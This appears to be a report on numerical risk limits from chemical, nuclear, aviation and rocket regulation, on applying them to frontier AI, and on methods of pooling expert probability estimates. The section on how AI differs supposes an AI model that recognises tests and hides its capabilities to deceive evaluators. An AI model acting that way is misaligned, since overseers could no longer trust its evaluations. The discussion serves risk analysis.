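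The number of deaths attached to that 1 in 5,000 later changed. An official committee on dangerous substances, studying the transport of chemicals, took the Canvey benchmark to be 500 deaths. The 2001 document kept the frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year but set the limit at 50 deaths. The committee had allowed an accident with a tenth of the deaths to happen ten times as often, so its rule would have allowed an accident that killed 50 people once in 500 years, which makes the 2001 limit ten times as strict. HSE cites Canvey as the basis for the limit and mentions the committee's endorsement, but does not explain the change where it introduces the limit. Part of the reason may be that Canvey was a cluster of plants, whereas the new limit covers a single site, but that is a guess.

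HSE also warned that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It seems even less likely to be valid for AI. HSE was slow to turn the number into policy even for chemical plants. HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) records another consultation on societal risk in July 2007, after which ministers agreed that work on implementation should begin.

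Limits can also depend on how much it costs to avoid the risk. HSE advises local authorities against most new housing where a resident's risk would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the maximum it tolerates from an existing plant. Refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with rebuilding a factory.

After the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that offshore operators set their own risk criteria and that the regulator, HSE, scrutinize them. As an exception, it recommended that HSE itself propose the first limit for the refuge where workers shelter from a fire or explosion. HSE suggested that fire or explosion should breach the refuge less than once in 1,000 years.

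### How to read an F-N curve

Regulators compare societal risks with limits on a graph called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill *N* or more people. To draw the curve, an analyst lists the possible accidents at a site and, for each value of *N*, adds up the frequencies of those that would kill at least *N* people.

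A hypothetical chemical site has three possible accidents. A fire that would kill 10 people happens once in 2,000 years, an explosion that would kill 50 happens once in 10,000 years, and a toxic cloud that would kill 200 happens once in 50,000 years.

| Deaths (*N*) | Chance per year of *N* or more deaths | British limit | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
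| 50 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 200 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 million |

The first row adds the frequencies of all three accidents, because each kills at least 10 people. The second row leaves out the fire, and the third includes only the toxic cloud. Only the middle figure in the British column is HSE's limit. The other two extend it using the dangerous-substances committee's rule that accidents with a tenth of the deaths may happen ten times as often.

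In every row, the site meets the British limit but breaks the Dutch one, by a factor of about 60 at 10 deaths and 800 at 200 deaths. The gap exists because the Dutch limit starts lower and falls faster. TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards* gives the general formula for such a limit as *C*/*N*^α, where *C* sets the height of the line and α sets how steeply it falls. Analysts draw both axes on logarithmic scales, which makes the limit a straight line with a downward slope of α.

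On a criterion line with a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is then the same everywhere on the line, so one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. With a slope of 2, as in the Netherlands, the accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare. Engineers call this special aversion to large accidents "risk aversion."

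The Dutch government set out its limits in a policy paper sent to parliament in 1989. For individual risk, it started from the lowest death rate of any age group, about 1 in 10,000 a year among children in their early teens, and decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to it, or 1 in a million a year. For societal risk, it started from 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and applied the slope of 2, which gives the formula 0.001/*N*². The societal line is only a guide, and local authorities may approve a plant that exceeds it if they justify the decision. Denmark's environmental agency (Danish EPA, 2009) found European practice converging on the same formula.

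A steeper slope may be justified because a disaster that kills 1,000 people in one town can also destroy the community, which 1,000 scattered road deaths would not do, and because the public seems to dread large accidents more. But a regulator with a steep limit will direct money toward preventing rare disasters even when the same money would save more lives if spent on common small accidents. Someone who thinks each death matters equally, however many others die with it, should prefer a slope of 1 unless large accidents do extra harm beyond the deaths. The British committee made no adjustment for aversion to large accidents, and accident statistics could not show whether it or the Dutch government was right.

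### The case against limit lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F-N limits, whatever their slope, are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The trouble is that a site fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however safe it is elsewhere. Suppose the limit is 0.01/*N* a year, the extended British line. At one site, the only possible accident kills 100 people and happens once in 9,000 years. The limit for 100 deaths is once in 10,000 years, so the site fails. A second site can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve runs exactly along the limit, so it passes. Yet the second site kills an average of 0.075 people a year, almost seven times the first site's 0.011.

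The inconsistency appears when two sites add the same hazard. In another invented example, site A has a yearly chance of 8 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 100 people, which is 80% of the limit. Site B has a yearly chance of 90 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 10 people, which is 90% of the limit, so site A looks slightly safer. Each site then installs an identical tank that adds a 3 in 100,000 chance of killing 100 people. Site A's chance of killing 100 rises to 11 in 100,000, above the limit of 10, while site B stays within the limit for every number of deaths. The regulator would have to reject the tank at the site it considered safer and allow it at the other, even though site A still causes fewer deaths on average.

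Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule from decision theory. The regulator gives each possible accident a disutility (a number for how bad it would be), multiplies it by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results. The regulator then prefers the option with the lowest total. Adding the same tank to both sites adds the same amount to both totals, so the sites' ranking can't change. The regulator can also account for a dread of large accidents by making the disutility of 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 times that of one death.

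People who use F-N curves usually reply that the line should prompt questions and leave the decision to people. Spouge and Skjong suggest that the shipping industry stop treating its F-N limits as rigid rules and, like the chemical industry, treat them as guidelines that encourage companies to reduce the risk of catastrophe. HSE admits that the technique has drawbacks but calls it helpful "in the absence of much else". It also notes that a full calculation of disutility would need weights for comparing, say, the death of a child with that of an elderly person, and that there are no generally agreed weights.

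This reply concedes the logical point, and I think it should when the rule decides whether a plant may operate. An inconsistent verdict only wastes some analysts' time if crossing the line triggers a closer look, but it matters a great deal if it closes a factory or lets a more dangerous one stay open. The missing weights are a weaker defense, because anyone who draws a line has already chosen how to trade frequency against deaths.

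### American nuclear power and the 0.1% rule

American law required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but didn't define the term. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no method existed for calculating the accident risk of the standard type of reactor until 1975. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety urged it to set numerical goals.

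The early proposals varied widely. An industry association suggested that a plant add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk of death. Chauncey Starr, of the electricity industry's research institute, proposed an upper bound ten times as high, because people normally accept about that much risk in daily life. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor company, described two possible policies for accidents that happen once in 10,000 reactor-years. A "balanced" policy would allow 100 eventual cancer deaths, and an "emphasized" policy would allow 0.1. This thousandfold gap reflected a disagreement about values, not about how reactors work.

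The advisory committee wanted to give large accidents extra weight, though much less than the Dutch did. It proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that an accident killing 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. The NRC did not adopt this. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years, and issued the final policy in 1986.

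The policy begins with a goal in words: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The NRC interpreted this with two numbers:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

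Reactor designers now translate the NRC's safety goals into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. These are 0.1% of the existing risks, assuming that about 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year and 1 in 500 die of cancer. The NRC thought an added 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It also said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the figure was a cautious choice, well below the level at which the risk might become significant.

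Small decisions about how to measure the risk changed how strict the goal was. The draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a reactor, while the final policy used ten miles. The longer distance made the goal easier to meet, because people 40 miles away would usually receive little radiation and including them lowers the average. The advisory committee also pointed out that the cancer goal does not depend on how many people are affected. A reactor near a million people has to meet the same percentage as one near a thousand, although an accident there could cause far more deaths. The policy's second goal in words is that the risk to society as a whole should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other ways of generating electricity, but the two percentages do not measure that risk.

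The goals leave out some risks. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring its probability. The NRC also has no goal for land contamination, though that was one of the main harms at Chernobyl. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the agency reconsidered adding one but decided to update its cost-benefit guidance instead.

### Limits on core damage and radiation releases

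An operator cannot easily show that a plant meets the 0.1% rule, because the calculation has to follow an accident from a broken pipe to a cancer death decades later. American regulators therefore also use limits on earlier steps in the chain as proxies for the risk of death.

The best-known limit is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe damage to the reactor core. It arose separately from the 0.1% rule. The advisory committee proposed the figure for a large-scale fuel melt in 1980, when it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the true frequency was much lower. The industry association proposed the same number because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across the whole industry. With 100 reactors, this limit allows an average of one such accident per century. The NRC included the limit in its drafts, dropped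 it from the 1986 policy, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful" benchmark.

The NRC derived its limit on large early releases of radiation from the health goals. These releases happen before people nearby can evacuate. Its staff used existing risk studies to estimate how rare such releases had to be for plants to meet the goal for prompt deaths, and arrived at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

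An earlier attempt at a proxy had gone badly. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radiation should be rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year but didn't define the term, and the staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the NRC let them stop. An organization that picks a round number for a proxy before working out how the proxy relates to the final harm can end up with a very different risk tolerance from the one it intended.

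The NRC uses these numbers mainly to judge whether its regulations are adequate and whether new requirements are worthwhile. None of the numbers is a license condition in itself, and plants must comply with the regulations whatever their calculated risk. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, similarly says that most of its numerical targets are not legal limits and that they derive from arguments made at public inquiries and from policy statements about risk.

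### Aircraft and rockets

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks like the most demanding of them all, but its derivation takes only three steps. American and European authorities give much the same account of it in their guidance to manufacturers:

1. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million flight-hours. New designs should do no worse.
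3. An aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, such as losing all control of the rudder and elevators. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them one in a billion.

The European guidance calls the figure of 100 conditions arbitrary. If an aircraft had 500 such conditions and each just met its limit, system failures would cause five times as many accidents as the authorities intended. Even with 100 conditions, each at its limit, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would have about one catastrophic system failure a year. The limit also doesn't cover the nine-tenths of accidents that have other causes, such as pilot error. The derivation is based on the safety record that the industry had already achieved, which new designs must not make worse, rather than on how much risk passengers would accept.

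The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public. Until 2016 it had a separate limit of 30 in a million per launch for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic gas and the blast wave from an explosion. It then replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, after publishing a proposal for comment in 2014. Its main technical argument was that estimates of launch risk are too uncertain to justify more than one significant digit.

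The three old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million, so the total barely changed. But a launch whose danger came almost entirely from debris could now pose more than three times as much risk as before. Because the FAA limits expected casualties, it gives no extra weight to accidents that kill or injure many people at once. It also applies the limit to each launch separately, so the public's yearly risk can grow with the number of launches even if every launch meets the limit.

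## Can industrial risk limits be applied to AI?

The simplest way to get a limit for AI would be to extend a line that regulators drew for chemical plants to larger numbers of deaths. Britain's limit for a major industrial site, 50 or more deaths no more than once in 5,000 years, lies on the line 0.01/*N* a year, where *N* is the minimum number of deaths. That line gives 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths and about 1 in a trillion for eight billion, roughly everyone alive. The Dutch line, 0.001/*N*², gives 1 in 10^15 a year for a million deaths.

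These results depend mostly on how steeply each limit falls as the death toll rises. The Dutch limit is 100 times as strict as the British one at ten deaths, but ten million times as strict at a million. Neither limit was meant for disasters that large. The Dutch government started from accidents that kill 10 people and HSE from accidents that kill 50, and HSE doubted that its limit was valid even for a burst dam. Regulators also disagree about much smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

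Limits on individual risk lead to a very different answer. If an event would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so a limit on one person's risk also limits the risk of extinction.

| Industrial limit | Highest yearly chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| British limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million |
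| British line for large accidents, extended | 1 in 800 billion |
| Dutch line for large accidents, extended | about 1 in 6 × 10^22 |

The extended British line is so strict because it limits a site with one possible accident to an average of 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century, however large the accident. That may be a reasonable limit for a chemical site, but no country's roads could meet it, and a technology used worldwide probably couldn't either.

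The limit on individual risk is more useful. If a chemical plant's neighbor shouldn't have to tolerate more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, it is hard to see why they should tolerate a higher chance from AI when everyone else would die too. This argument assumes that AI doesn't offer the people at risk a benefit that a chemical plant can't. The limit is also only an upper bound, since losing all of humanity is presumably worse than losing one person.

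### Why nobody could show that an AI system complies

A developer that accepted the extended British line would have to show that its system had less than a 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing a million people. No accident record could be long enough to show this, so the developer would have to calculate the risk.

Aircraft manufacturers also have to meet a limit far below any failure rate they can measure in tests. Suppose an aircraft has three separate hydraulic systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 flight-hours. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure how often each system fails and calculate how often all three fail together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as a target for the safety argument rather than a measured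 rate.

An AI developer could also combine three safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. But multiplying their failure rates gives the probability that all three fail only if the failures are independent, and someone who disguises a request well enough to get past the model's training may well get past the filter and the monitoring too.

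The calculation can also be wrong. Suppose analysts put the risk at the limit of 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they overlooked a path to disaster that makes the true risk 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in a million to the risk, 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, the analysts would need to be almost certain that they had overlooked nothing, and nobody can be that certain about a technology this new. The same doubt would barely matter if the limit were 1 in 10,000.

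### What researchers have proposed

Proposals for AI mostly borrow the form of industrial limits but leave the numbers open or give them only as examples. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a tolerance combine a probability, a severity and a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, it proposes describing the harm in words and putting a number only on its probability. Its example is a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

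As a real limit, 10% a year would be very lax, since it allows about a 65% chance of at least one such attack in ten years. However, the example is meant to show the format, and the harm might be as small as a brief power cut. Campos and colleagues also say that developers must justify any significant departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis, so a developer that adopted the 10% figure would need to justify it extensively.

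*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination, and states most of its thresholds as capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is a model that is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues would like to add probabilities, but they leave the percentages in their sample wording as *x*, *y* and *z*. They do give a figure for discrimination, where auditors can count outcomes. The ratio of two groups' rates should usually be between 0.8 and 1.2.

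Without reliable probabilities, Raman and colleagues would set thresholds cautiously, at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes severe. For models that anyone can download, which the developer cannot recall, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability. They also point out that a developer can compare either its average estimate or the upper end of its uncertainty range with the threshold, and that the second test is stricter. Their hope for "good, not perfect" thresholds is sensible while evidence is scarce, but two companies could follow this advice and accept very different risks, because one could interpret "substantial" as a 20% increase and the other as a tenfold increase.

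The experts Caputo and colleagues convened at Oxford proposed sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, for example "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". They would define the tiers with probabilities where possible, as in cybersecurity. Where that isn't possible, they would use representative scenarios, and the top tier would mean that a scenario had fully come true. They would use capability thresholds only as a last resort. Each boundary would have a safety buffer, which would be larger for more uncertain measurements and more serious tiers.

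Other proposals focus on who chooses the number. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies have to prove that they meet it, and inspectors check. The comparison also shows that limits can vary greatly between agencies, even for much the same technology. France limits reactor failure to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a tenth of the United States limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, which standards bodies would then turn into enforceable technical requirements. It cites aviation as a model but recognizes that AI often has no accident record to start from. Aviation regulators had one, so they largely avoided the value judgment that a public body for AI would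 have to make.

Red lines are an attempt to avoid setting acceptable probabilities. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the idea draws on arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. A red line works well for an action that a developer can simply refrain from, such as connecting a model to nuclear weapons. It works less well for an outcome such as a model escaping human control, because a developer can eliminate that risk only by not building the model. If the model is built, someone still has to decide what probability of escape is acceptable.

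### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

A developer has to turn the risk tolerance into something engineers can test, no matter who chooses it. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving a capability threshold by mapping the paths from a model's abilities to harm. Because a complete map is extremely difficult to make, they suggest starting with a few key scenarios. The limit for those scenarios should then be stricter than the limit for all harm, since they account for only part of it.

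In an invented example, ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is therefore about 0.1%. A new model would raise each group's chance to 0.05%, and the yearly risk to about 0.5%. If the developer will tolerate an increase of only 0.1 percentage points, its safeguards must remove 0.3 of the 0.4 points that the model adds, or three quarters. Repeating the calculation for weaker and stronger models gives a schedule:

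| Each group's chance of success with the unprotected model | Added yearly risk | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.1 points | none |
| 0.05% | 0.4 points | 75% |
| 0.11% | 1 point | 90% |
| 0.51% | 4.9 points | 98% |

The first row gives the capability threshold: the developer needs safeguards once the model more than doubles an attacker's chance. According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the tolerance, the capability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. They say that few safeguards exist in practice against the worst risks, so capability is what a developer can vary. If the best available safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, this developer must not release a model that, without them, would raise a group's chance above 0.11%.

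Removing three quarters of the added risk is harder than blocking three quarters of dangerous requests, because attackers can try again. Suppose each group makes ten independent attempts to get help, and a single success gives it the model's full assistance. To keep three quarters of the groups from ever succeeding, the safeguards must block about 97% of attempts, or 99.7% if each group makes 100 attempts.

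The required safeguards also depend on how many groups attempt an attack. If the model's help leads 20 more groups to try, the yearly risk without safeguards rises to about 1.5%, and safeguards must remove about 93% of the added risk instead of 75%. Developers can't easily count these groups, although they can measure how often their filters work.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempt this kind of calculation for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On their central assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year.

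They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. To stay below it, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the model were open to the public. The researchers treat this as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any company's safeguards meet it.

The $68 billion figure is a rough illustration, because the researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and left out how AI helps defenders. About 73% of it comes from phishing and other common crime, though removing that would still leave $18 billion. The $1 billion benchmark is also questionable, because California's figure describes a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A $1 billion limit on average yearly damage would also permit a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

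Anterola and colleagues therefore base their threshold on a test of what a model can do, rather than on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's policy had a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's did not, so only GPT-5.5 triggered its developer's threshold, even though it did worse on this test. A common test would have treated both models the same way, regardless of the dollar value of the risk.

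For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number. An attacker has to complete every stage, from planning to release, so a model that makes planning much easier may add little risk if obtaining or preparing the material remains very hard. But some stages can be completed in several ways. If an attacker has three independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 14%. Analysts who considered only one way would underestimate the risk almost threefold.

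### How AI differs from a plant or an aircraft

A chemical plant has a fence, an inventory of dangerous substances and a known number of neighbors, so its owner can list the possible accidents and draw an F-N curve. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know everything people will do with it, and the harm could occur anywhere. Ziosi and colleagues add that other companies adapt models and build them into their own products, which makes it harder to distinguish producers from users. There is no standard way to list everyone involved or divide the responsibility among them.

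Some critics conclude that a risk limit makes no more sense for AI than for electricity, since nobody expects electricity suppliers to foresee every use. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem when deciding which consequences a person is responsible for, and that regulators could likewise specify which harms count. They think limits are most justified for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company that adapted the model could be held accountable. This settles responsibility reasonably well, but a developer would still have to estimate the chance of harms it may not have thought of.

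The second difference is that many AI risks come from people who intend harm. Unlike corrosion in a plant, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and tells others about it, so a failure rate measured last month may be far too low today. Older industries offer little precedent here. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, and Raman and colleagues note that aviation regulators address misuse through measures such as access control and staff screening. The relevant information is also divided between AI companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack.

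Unlike industrial equipment, an AI model may also be an adversary. If it can distinguish a test from real use, it might hide what it can do during the test. Raman and colleagues would treat a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators as an intolerable risk in its own right, since none of its other test results would be reliable.

AI also changes much faster than the technologies regulators wrote their limits for. The NRC took about six years to turn early proposals into final safety goals, and reactors changed little in that time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did not complete the simulated network attack in any of ten attempts, and two months later Mythos Preview completed it in six. Campos and colleagues illustrated their method in early 2025 with a fictional threshold of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. By mid-2026 models scored about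 93%, too close to the maximum for the test to be of much use. A model can also become more dangerous after release if users find better tools for it or new ways around its safeguards.

European transport regulators handle new technology by requiring each new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. This works for trains because existing trains are already fairly safe. AI has no such baseline, and if each model is only compared with the last one, the total risk can grow.

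Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed these difficulties with AI developers at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records the objection that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. This is a good answer to the view that it is too early to discuss how much risk to accept, but a weaker answer to the problem of measurement. Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves separately and combine the results, while AI developers can't yet divide a model into parts with known failure rates.

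All three differences make it harder to estimate the risk or to keep the estimate current. They matter much less to how much risk people should have to tolerate, since dying in an AI-assisted attack is no better than dying in a gas explosion. A regulator could therefore start from an industrial limit on individual risk while accepting that nobody can yet prove they meet it.

### Using a limit without a reliable estimate

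A company that refuses to choose a number, perhaps because it thinks a number it can't check is worse than none, leaves its risk tolerance implicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one company never mentioned a risk tolerance but implied one through its capability thresholds, such as when a model would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon of mass destruction. Campos and colleagues object that most outsiders cannot work out a tolerance that a company expresses only through its choice of safeguards.

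Outsiders could sometimes work out a company's risk tolerance from its decisions. If the developer in the earlier example released its model with safeguards that removed only half of the added risk, it would have accepted an increase of 0.2 points, regardless of its stated policy. This calculation depends on the company's own risk estimate, so if that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, the implied tolerance could be too. A company may also accept a risk in one release that it would refuse in another, so it may not have a consistent tolerance. That would be a reason to choose a number in advance, which is also harder to adjust to suit a model that the company has already built and wants to sell.

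A strict limit could tempt companies to lower their estimates instead of their risks. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require companies to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack so that no assessor can easily steer the final figure. Because today's estimates are so unreliable, they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold that appears too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the capability had large benefits.

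On its own, "inform" is too weak, because a company could note that it had exceeded its limit and release the model anyway. Koessler and colleagues offer stronger versions, in which exceeding the limit could oblige the company to run more tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. The last option would give the number a consequence without treating it as precise. It would also be closer to the practice of American nuclear regulators and Dutch local authorities than an automatic ban would, because they don't treat their numbers as absolute either.

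## How are experts' probabilities for rare AI harms collected and combined?

There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so any estimate that a company compares with its risk threshold has to come largely from people's judgment. Informal judgment has several faults: the most senior person speaks first and the others adjust, people answer slightly different questions without noticing, and nobody writes down the reasons. Expert elicitation is a family of procedures for limiting these faults. Other industries use it on a large scale. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 1990 study of accident risks at five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts worked over several years to estimate hundreds of quantities.

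### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It runs in rounds:

1. Every expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down a probability, with reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, including the arguments of people far from the rest.
3. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the rounds continue until the numbers settle.

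Anonymity lets junior researchers contradict famous ones, who can also change their minds without losing face. However, three rounds typically take three to four months. Agreement at the end is also weak evidence of accuracy, since experts may move toward the group's average simply because it is the average.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies within the range. For example, an expert might put an attack's chance of success between 2% and 20%, guess 5%, and be 80% sure of the range. The group then discusses the differences, which often come from different readings of the question. Each expert then gives a second set of private estimates, and the facilitator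 combines them with a formula, so the experts don't need to agree.

In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), experts combine their views through discussion. Each expert first gives a median and quartiles privately. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves side by side. After a discussion, the group agrees on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing it. An expert can accept that curve even if she would have drawn a different one. The drawback is that a confident speaker can sway the whole group, which the Delphi method prevents by keeping experts anonymous.

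### Cooke's classical model

Delphi, IDEA and SHELF usually treat the experts as equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, proposed testing them first. In his classical model, experts answer "seed questions", often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers to many questions should fall in these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

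The calibration score measures how far an expert departs from that pattern. If *p*ᵢ is the expected share for bin *i* and *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that landed there, the distance between them is

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

With *q* seed questions, the calibration score is *C* = 1 − *F*(2*qI*), where *F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do this badly.

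An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow relative to a flat distribution over the plausible values. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The pooled answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

In an invented example, two experts answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall in the four bins 1, 4, 5 and 0 times for the careful expert, which gives her a calibration score of 0.68, and 2, 3, 2 and 3 times for the overconfident one. About one true answer should have fallen outside his 90% ranges, but five did, so his score is 0.014. Even if his information score is twice hers because his ranges are narrower, she gets about 96% of the weight. With a calibration cutoff of 0.05, she gets all of it.

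The seed questions have to resemble the real ones. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, a 2019 application of the model, the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, and the experts then estimated future changes.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison across 45 studies, in which Cooke's weights beat a simple average in 44. But Cooke and his coauthor scored the results by multiplying calibration by information, which is also how the weights are set, so the comparison may have favored his method. A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the pooled answers on the rest. When Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in 2017, Cooke's weights still beat a simple average in most of them, though by less. This is reasonable evidence for weighting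 when the target questions resemble the seed questions.

Ten questions, however, are few for measuring an expert's calibration. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If all ten concern prices in the same year, one unforeseen shock can make a good expert miss most of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence. The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference to the result. In a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, Lorenz and Fritz found that performance weighting and equal weighting gave similar medians for 2050 under high warming.

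### Three experts and one limit

Whether a model passes can depend on the formula used to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the developer's limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. The arithmetic mean of the estimates is about 1 in 300, which is over the limit, but the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, which is under it.

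| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Within the 0.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add, then divide by three) | 0.34% | No, more than three times over |
| Geometric mean (multiply, then take the cube root) | 0.01% | Yes, by a factor of ten |
| Median (the middle estimate) | 0.01% | Yes, by a factor of ten |

One argument for the arithmetic mean is that it follows from the laws of probability if exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be the one. It also gives the same total when analysts split a risk into parts. For example, two experts might both put the total risk at 1.01%, with one assigning 1% to biological attacks and 0.01% to cyberattacks, and the other doing the reverse. Taking the geometric mean for each type of attack gives 0.1% and 0.1%, a total of 0.2%, which is about a fifth of either expert's total. The arithmetic mean gives 1.01% whether or not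 the risk is split.

The weakness of a simple average is that the highest estimate dominates. In the example with three experts, the estimate of 1 in 100 accounts for 99% of the pooled figure. Without that estimate, the pooled figure would drop from 0.34% to 0.005%.

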